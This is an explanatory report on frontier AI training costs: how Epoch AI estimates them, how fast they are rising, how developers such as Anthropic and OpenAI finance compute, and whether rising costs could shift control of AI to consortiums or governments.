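# Will rising training costs push frontier AI into consortiums or governments, and who would then control it?

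## What is the argument that AI will become too expensive for private companies?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private companies build nearly all of them, and the cost has grown severalfold every few years. Since at least 2018, researchers have asked what happens when that cost exceeds what any single company can afford. One answer is that groups of companies or governments will pay instead and gain control of the technology. On this view, if governments pay with public money, the resulting systems belong to the public.

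### Models, training runs and compute

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The weights start out random. During pre-training, the developer's computers give the model text, have it predict the next word fragment, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for trillions of fragments. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the computers adjust the weights to favour whatever led to success. This whole process is called a training run. Developers carry out many experimental runs before the final one, which produces the model they release. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference and has separate costs.

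Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. A developer that uses 10,000 chips for 100 days, and gets 400 trillion useful operations a second from each, performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. To get five times as much compute in the same 100 days, the developer would need 50,000 such chips, or chips five times as fast.

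In practice, the frontier is also usually defined by training compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) counts a model as a frontier model if it ranked among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The threshold therefore rises with every large release, and a developer that spends the same amount each year falls behind.

Developers have kept buying compute because it has kept improving their models. Epoch AI, the research institute that led the cost study, writes in its overview *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance". Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, relating a model's performance to its size and training data, so a developer can estimate the gain from a larger run before paying for it.

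In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether this reasoning still held. Amodei said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little compared with about seven factors. The first five are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training goal that can scale; the last two concern numerical stability. He added that reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern as pre-training, and that other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time.

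That logarithm explains why spending multiplies. If a score *S* depends on compute *C* as *S* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *C*, each further gain of *b* points takes ten times the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that the biggest AI computing clusters have kept pace. Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he drew from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and compute to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a genuine puzzle, but guessed that it would not matter in practice. If a method could learn as efficiently as a person, progress would depend less on spending.

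### The five premises

The argument from rising costs to public ownership runs as follows.

1. The cost of training a frontier model keeps rising.
2. That cost will exceed what any one company can raise.
3. Consortiums of companies, or states, will then pay.
4. Whoever pays for a system controls it.
5. A system that the public pays for therefore belongs to the public.

The argument combines claims that need different kinds of evidence, and the people who made them often had other conclusions in mind. Figures on spending and company finances help in judging whether costs will exceed what a single firm can afford. Whether a consortium or a state steps in depends on willingness as well as means, since developers who run out of money can also stop scaling or train smaller models. Whether funders gain control, and whether that control leads to public ownership, depends on contracts, law and politics.

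### Who said what

Ryan Carey worked through an early version of the cost argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018). OpenAI had just found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The price of computation was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years. Carey combined the two rates and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from about $10 million, his rough figure for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go.

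He then estimated the most that a company or a government could spend on one experiment. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion a year, so he took $20 billion as the limit for a private actor. For the United States government he assumed 1% of annual economic output, or $200 billion, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Costs would have to rise tenfold 3.3 times to go from $10 million to $20 billion, which at Carey's rates would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. Reaching $200 billion would require 4.3 tenfold increases and take 4.9 to 6 years. Only a state could have paid for the largest experiments during the period between those two points, which would last a little over a year.

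Carey did not predict that the state would do so. He concluded that the trend had to end, and presented his dates as upper bounds, with an extra three to four years if specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper. The trend broke well before it reached either ceiling. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post that revisited OpenAI's chart, estimates that the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years.

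Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. They conclude in their abstract that "only the most well-funded organizations" will then be able to finance such models, and in the body of the paper they specify "a handful of large companies and government institutions". They therefore include governments among those that could afford frontier training, but they do not forecast that states will replace companies. On control, they note that a small number of developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but that the public might lack oversight of a powerful technology.

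In TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, Cottier himself warned that rising costs would leave only very well-funded companies able to compete, entrenching those that were already powerful. The magazine's list of organizations able to keep pace included Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are backed by the tech giants, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which is funded by the government of the United Arab Emirates. As a sign of consolidation, the magazine noted that most of the staff of Inflection AI had moved to Microsoft, the start-up's biggest investor.

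A few weeks earlier, in an April 2024 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Amodei had agreed that the largest models were getting more and more expensive and that anyone who wanted to build one would have to find the money. He gave three ways to do so: be a large company, partner with one in some way, or turn to a government. He did not say that the first two would stop being available.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and his co-author Nathan Sanders called for a state programme for a different reason. They wanted Washington to fund and direct the development of AI models because they thought technology companies did not deserve the public's trust, and they did not claim that those companies would run short of money. In Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People*, they noted that a single training run cost upward of $100 million and that corporations were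 not the only bodies able to afford that: "Governments can do it, too." They rejected the cheaper option of having the government buy or license models from private developers, because it would give the public no detailed insight into, or control over, how those models work and how companies train them.

National rivalry was another reason given for state funding. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The wording did not mention cost. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* takes this to mean a project that the US government starts, that brings private computing resources together, and that spends a share of national output on compute similar to that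 of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks. Carey had used the same two programmes to judge how much a state could spend, but here they are models for what it should do.

Public AI's *Airbus for AI* bases its case for consortiums on scale, arguing that the largest and most integrated firms have the advantage at every stage of the supply chain, from data and chips to training and talent. The title refers to the aircraft maker that European states built up out of several national firms. Its evidence includes ChatGPT's share of the world market for consumer chatbots, which was about 80% in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the market in France. On this argument, if a country's best-known developer cannot win its home market alone, mid-sized countries should pool their efforts.

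### Possible funders

*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, leaves open who will pay for training, whereas the five premises have companies giving way to consortiums or states. It starts from the growing need of foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) for electricity and advanced chips. Some people expect world-changing gains in productivity and well-being, with large advantages for whoever moves first, if governments coordinate national and global resources behind the investment. Others think the private sector may well raise the money itself. The paper sets out a framework of plausible futures according to who pays for training, which officials and companies can use to consider when, and whether, each way of funding makes sense.

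State funding could take several forms, which might cost taxpayers about the same but would put different people in charge. IAPS's forecasting study *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* asked participants how a project led by the US government might build and acquire a very advanced future system. They gave 14% to a consortium under government leadership, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to a nationalised company and 3% to legal compulsion of a private company. If such a project succeeded, they gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it and a 54% chance that a civilian department, such as the Department of Energy, would.

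### From paying to owning

The idea that the payer should also be the owner came up in a public dispute in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told a conference that the US government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans, but she withdrew the remark after fierce criticism. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, then wrote that it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure themselves, in which case "the upside of that should flow to the government as well", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). Altman was talking about buildings and machines, and owning a data centre does not by itself give a government ownership of a model that someone else trains there.

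The US government has supported private infrastructure before without owning it. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, a commentary on Friar's proposal, describes how the government backed the transcontinental railroad in the nineteenth century with land grants and long-term loans to private railroad companies. A loan guarantee is a weaker form of support, because the government pays only if the borrower defaults.

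### Four powers of control

"Control" of an AI system covers at least four powers, and different parties can hold them. For example, a health ministry might pay a contractor to train a model that answers patients' questions. The ministry would specify the languages and medical subjects, but the contract would let the contractor keep the weights. The model would run in the data centres of a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that build and rent out computing on the largest scale, and the hyperscaler would set the terms for hospitals to use it.

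| Power | What the holder can do | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on training | Choose what the model learns, and whether to train a successor | The ministry for this model, the contractor for the next |
| Holding the weights | Copy, alter, move or delete the model | The contractor |
| Setting the terms of access | Admit or exclude users, fix prices, suspend the service | The cloud company |
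| Receiving the income | Keep the fees that users pay | The contractor and the cloud company |

The ministry has paid for everything, yet it needs the cloud company's consent to open the service to rural clinics free of charge. If it falls out with the contractor, it has no copy of the model to take elsewhere. The contractor can adapt the weights and sell the result to insurers. One more clause in the contract could change much of this by giving the ministry its own copy of the weights and the right to use them. The ministry could then hire another host and set its own terms there. It could also have the weights published, making the system an open-weight model. Any hospital with enough hardware could then run it without asking the ministry, the contractor or the cloud company, and none of the three could recall the copies.

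## How much does it cost to train a frontier model, and how fast is the cost rising?

The first premise, that frontier training keeps getting more expensive, is the easiest of the five to measure. Developers rarely publish their training costs, so most public figures are outside estimates. Most of those come from Epoch AI, which bases them on how many chips a developer used and for how long. The 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues remains the main source for the growth rate, though Epoch AI has since published a higher one. Epoch AI has also found that the training run that produces a model is a small part of what its developer spends on computing.

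### How Epoch AI prices a training run

A developer that buys chips for a training run still owns them when the run ends. It can train another model on them, serve customers with them or rent them out. Cottier and colleagues therefore count only the value the hardware loses during training (the amortised cost), plus the cost of electricity.

The researchers start from the price of one chip and multiply it by about 1.64 to include the server's ordinary processors, memory and cables. The servers also need a network to exchange results during training. The researchers estimate that the network accounts for 19% of a cluster's price, so they add about 23% to the price of the servers, since 1 / (1 − 0.19) ≈ 1.23.

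Chips lose value because newer ones do the same work for less money. The researchers take the rate of loss from the past improvement in chip performance per dollar, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If a chip has been on the market for *t* years when training starts, then

start value = purchase cost × 10<sup>−0.14*t*</sup>

or about 72% of the purchase cost after one year. The run uses up part of that value in proportion to its chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour:

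amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.322

A year has 8,760 hours, and the chip loses value at a yearly rate of 0.322 (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. Each chip cost $20,000, or about $40,000 with its share of the servers and network, so the cluster cost $400 million. If the chips had been on the market for a year when training began, each chip and its share of the equipment was worth about $29,000, and the cluster loses about $26 million in value during the run. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.3 kilowatts, the run uses 31 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $3 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $29 million, about a fourteenth of the cluster's price.

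A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. At $2 an hour, the same run would cost $48 million. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave figures about twice as high on average. They think these figures overstate the true cost, because large developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

Google's models are the hardest to price, because Google trains them on TPUs, chips it designs itself and has never sold. The researchers made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the prices of comparable Nvidia chips, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, the two estimates were about $2,200 and $12,100 per chip, which gave a mean of about $5,200. The estimated chip cost for a Google model could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction.

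### Growth up to 2024

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's June 2024 summary of the first results, applied the method to 45 frontier models. It estimated that costs grew 2.4-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), or 2.6-fold using rental prices. A later version of the paper covers 41 models and has the same central estimate, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9 and a rental estimate of 2.5-fold. The later interval is narrower partly because it is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one.

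Excluding models trained on Google's TPU chips changes the estimated growth rate more than the choice between versions does. When Cottier and colleagues left these models out, the estimate rose to about threefold a year, a statistically significant difference. This estimate uses only 22 models, but it suggests that 2.4-fold a year may be low for developers who buy their chips from Nvidia.

At the time, the two most expensive training runs with public estimates were GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a run across the frontier models in the study, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

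These figures exclude the cost of the staff who built the models and the experiments they ran first. The researchers estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. They counted the contributors named in each model's technical paper, guessed how much time each had spent on it, and assumed median pay of about $330,000 a year, including shares. In the June summary, hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Gemini Ultra had the highest share for staff, but its paper listed 941 contributors against 284 for GPT-4, and the researchers suspect they overestimated its labour cost. The hardware cost of the entire development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

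The estimates omit the cost of data centre buildings, training data and loan interest, so the true cost is higher than the published figure. These omissions affect the estimated growth rate less, unless their share of the total cost is changing.

The projection that costs will pass $1 billion by 2027 starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they rise 28-fold in 3.8 years, to $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The ends of the growth rate's 90% interval give about $560 million and $2.3 billion. The paper notes that Amodei expected a run costing close to $1 billion as early as 2024. Epoch AI later found that the final runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly that year cost about $500 million together, so none of them was that large.

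### Is the cost now rising 3.5-fold a year?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, but gives no interval and doesn't describe the method. The figure appears to come from two other rates on the page. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, spending on training compute would grow 5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4-fold a year.

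The 2.4-fold rate begins in 2016 and covers the ten largest models at any given time, including programs for playing games and recognising images. The compute trend begins in 2020 and covers the five largest language models. Because the two rates cover different periods and models, the gap between them does not show that costs have risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI still gives the lower rate, 2.4-fold, in its table of costs by model (Epoch AI), and its *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that growth of two- to threefold a year will continue until 2030.

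The most expensive training run with a public cost estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. It reached that cost both by assuming the chips were rented at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour and by adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI derived it largely from xAI's public statements about how far it had scaled up from Grok 3, and says those statements are often vague.

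From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the highest estimated cost of a training run rose twelvefold in 2.3 years. That is about 2.9-fold a year, between the published rates of 2.4-fold and 3.5-fold. If growth continued for another year after Grok 4, the most expensive run of July 2026 would have cost about $1.2 billion at the lower rate and $1.7 billion at the higher. At either rate, the first billion-dollar run would have come before 2027.

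No public estimate confirms that training costs have kept rising since Grok 4. It is the newest entry in Epoch AI's table, which has no cost for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, any of Anthropic's Claude models, any Gemini model after 1.5 Pro, or any model released in 2026. Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Newer models may have used more, but their developers have not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell. A new flagship model also doesn't have to cost more than the last one. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

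### Four different costs

News reports and political arguments often conflate four cost figures that can differ by a factor of ten or more.

| Figure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | The computation that yields the released model | About $490 million for Grok 4 |
| R&D compute | All experiments and final runs in a period | About $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 |
| Whole compute bill | R&D compute plus inference | About $6.8 billion at OpenAI in 2024 |
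| Capital cost | The up-front price of chips, buildings and power supply | About $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre |

The figures for OpenAI come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw. According to the documents, OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training compute that year, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of research spending that the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and the R&D total, training plus research, $5 billion. The totals are approximate because the documents included a forecast for the final quarter.

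OpenAI's largest final run of that period trained GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges, such as 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $350 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to see whether such a small share was normal. Both Chinese companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. To estimate each released model's training cost, Denain and Wu divided its training compute by the useful speed of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each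 company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, to allow for the time between training and release.

Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, tests of ideas, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which Denain and Wu regard as a lower bound. They add that final runs probably account for a larger share of actual computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

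These results make the experiments look more expensive than they did in 2024. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on evidence from a few older models and from Meta. The new shares correspond to factors of about 10 at OpenAI, 8 at Z.ai and 4 at MiniMax. The two sets of figures are not quite comparable, because a company's total includes basic research and failed projects that belong to no released model. The company total is the better guide to who can afford to stay at the frontier, because a developer has to pay for its failures too. If a developer's one large final run cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, and it divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, its R&D compute would cost $12 billion to $18 billion. A rival that can learn from others' results might skip some of the experiments and catch up for less money.

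The total compute bill also includes inference, which grows as a company gains customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. These 2026 figures are not the cost of training a model, and part of the increase pays for services that bring in revenue.

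### The price of the machines

A developer that builds its own cluster must pay the capital cost of the hardware before it can train anything. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run. The amortised cost is much lower because the run took up only a small part of the hardware's useful life, and the owner could use the machines for other work afterwards. The capital cost of frontier hardware has grown 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.1 to 3.0), about as fast as the amortised cost.

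The largest data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Estimates per gigawatt vary because some count only the power that reaches the servers, while others count everything the site draws, including cooling. Epoch AI has estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but it typically finds a figure closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

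A developer can avoid this outlay by renting. OpenAI owned little hardware in 2024, so cloud companies bore the capital cost and OpenAI paid its share through rent. Owners can also spread the cost over the life of the equipment. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $8.5 billion in total, including depreciation and running costs. The barrier to entry is $38 billion for a newcomer that wants to own a frontier cluster, but the annual cost matters more if it can rent a site that someone else has already built.

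If current trends continue, the computing cluster for a leading model would cost about $200 billion by 2030, close to 1% of current annual US output. Epoch AI calculated that figure in *AI in 2030* by extrapolating the growth of training compute to a run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025 used. But Epoch AI expects the amortised cost of each model to be in the billions.

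Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, the cost of a training run would reach $16 billion after five years if it doubled annually and $119 billion if it tripled. By the formula in the 2024 paper, the projected cluster's $200 billion worth of hardware loses about $64 billion of its value in a full year, so a run of a few months could not use up $119 billion. Either the cluster would have to cost much more than $200 billion, or training costs will grow more slowly than threefold a year.

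### What could slow the growth

The length of the training run has the least room to grow of the factors that determine training compute. Epoch AI found from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the start, and a rival that begins later with better ones can overtake it.

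A developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date can train for longer only by starting earlier, with worse hardware and methods. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the value of a run lasting *T* years is proportional to *T* × e<sup>−*gT*</sup>, which is highest at *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money. This gives *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length, beyond which a longer run would produce a worse model, is about 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the inputs, it could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. On the trend since 2020, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, although *AI in 2030* cites reports that they have already settled at about two months.

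A limit on the length of training runs would make the capital cost rise faster. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, the cluster's computing power has to grow 3.6-fold a year for training compute to grow fivefold. If runs stop lengthening, the cluster's computing power has to grow fivefold. The chip-hours and, roughly, the amortised cost are the same in both cases, but the developer needs many more chips at once if runs stop lengthening. Epoch AI expects that developers might respond by building faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, and that compute growth could otherwise slow after 2027.

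Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but developers cannot always get it quickly, even when they can pay for it. Training Gemini Ultra required about 35 megawatts. In their 2024 summary, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated the trend in power use and concluded that AI supercomputers would need gigawatts by 2029. The New Carlisle site has reached that level about three years early, so power has not yet held back the largest builders, though a single training run may not use a site's full capacity. Epoch AI expects the power demand of frontier AI to grow about 2.1-fold a year for the next few years. It also expects developers to split large workloads among several data centres so that no single local grid has to supply all the power.

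Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. If the capital cost keeps rising 2.5-fold a year, a company that starts building now for a frontier run in two years must pay for a cluster about six times as expensive as today's. Because of this delay, the sites planned for 2028 give some idea of how much computing power developers will have. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is the largest site by then, the computing power of the largest site will have grown about 2.5-fold in fourteen months. Training compute is growing much faster, at fivefold a year, so developers would have to combine sites or use a larger part of each one for training.

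The supply of chips sets a more distant limit. When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. That capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold. At those rates, a run's share of capacity would roughly double each year and reach 100% after about five to seven years. Long before then, either runs would have to grow more slowly or factories would have to produce chips much faster. Faster production would be hard to finance because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI points out that accelerating it further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

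Developers may also run short of human-written text. The public supply is between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, the word fragments that models process, and training sets have been growing 2.7-fold a year, so the largest runs could use all of it before 2030. Developers can turn to images, video and model-generated text, but nobody yet knows how much those will help. Generated text also takes extra computing to produce and check, so a shortage of human writing could raise development costs further.

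In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judges that none of these technical obstacles clearly stops the trend before 2030. It considers investment the greatest uncertainty, because companies must pay for clusters years before the models earn anything. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the largest developers were planning infrastructure worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits could cover.

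## Can companies keep paying for it?

The second premise is that frontier AI will cost more than any one company can raise. A company can earn money, borrow it or sell shares, so private funding fails only if costs grow faster than all three combined. Until recently, outsiders had to judge this from leaked documents and press reports. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq, which required it to publish its accounts.

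### What the developers earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its operating costs exceeded its revenue by $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025. These annual figures are the most reliable available because US rules require an independent auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were therefore $12.65 billion, well above the $9.7 billion Epoch AI had estimated from press reports, though non-cash costs such as shares given to staff may explain part of the gap.

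Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its own unaudited statements. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and had recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, without those charges and share-based pay, the company made a profit of 15% of revenue. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can exchange for shares, and when its shares become more valuable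 it must record the increase as a loss, although it pays no cash.

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to the analyst firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. Epoch AI gives a matching figure of nearly $10 billion, so the number probably comes from the company rather than from an independent estimate. These costs were 201% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the third quarter they were 58%.

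A company with Anthropic's revenue can now easily afford a single frontier training run. If the most expensive run of mid-2026 cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, as published growth rates suggest, it would take 7% to 10% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. A year of R&D compute, at $12 billion to $18 billion, would take 18% to 27% of annual revenue at that quarter's rate.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures are weaker evidence. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses press reports to put its revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. A full year of revenue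 at August's rate would not cover that spending. In September 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected its cash spending through 2029 to exceed its cash income by $115 billion, but that forecast predates most of the company's recent growth.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Such sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

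The hyperscalers back both developers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
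| OpenAI's revenue run rate, August 2026 | Over $40 billion a year | Press reports |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | About $50 billion | Testimony by its president |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2025 | $416 billion | Vanguard's total of reported spending |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | $777 billion | Vanguard's total for a year not yet complete |

So far, revenue has grown faster than the cost of training, which rises 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year according to published estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (You and Bye).

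### How Anthropic financed its data centres

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its revenue run rate was then below $9 billion. In an August 2026 case study, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders agreed to much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so it is a good test of whether they would lend to a developer based on expected growth.

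The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company created for this one transaction. That company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment delivered.

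Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The safest $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds, and the next $24 billion pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid after the rest and pays 8.5%. At that rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million a year more in interest. Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than that, because those lenders also get a lower rate for being repaid earlier.

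In an extreme case, if Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the guaranteed lenders would receive that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom. The unguaranteed lenders would lose everything. Broadcom could also take over the lease and look for another user.

The buildings have separate financing. Companies set up for five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They will rent the data centres to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply the space to Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf also committed to fund any work needed to finish the buildings. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. The lenders there still charge 7.75%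 interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to possible delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A building is late or over budget | The site's developer, and its lenders if the developer can't finish |
| Fluidstack stops paying rent | Google in part, then the lenders to that site |
| Anthropic stops paying for the chips | The unguaranteed lenders first, then Broadcom up to its limit |
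| Customers buy less than Anthropic planned | Anthropic, which still owes its lease payments |

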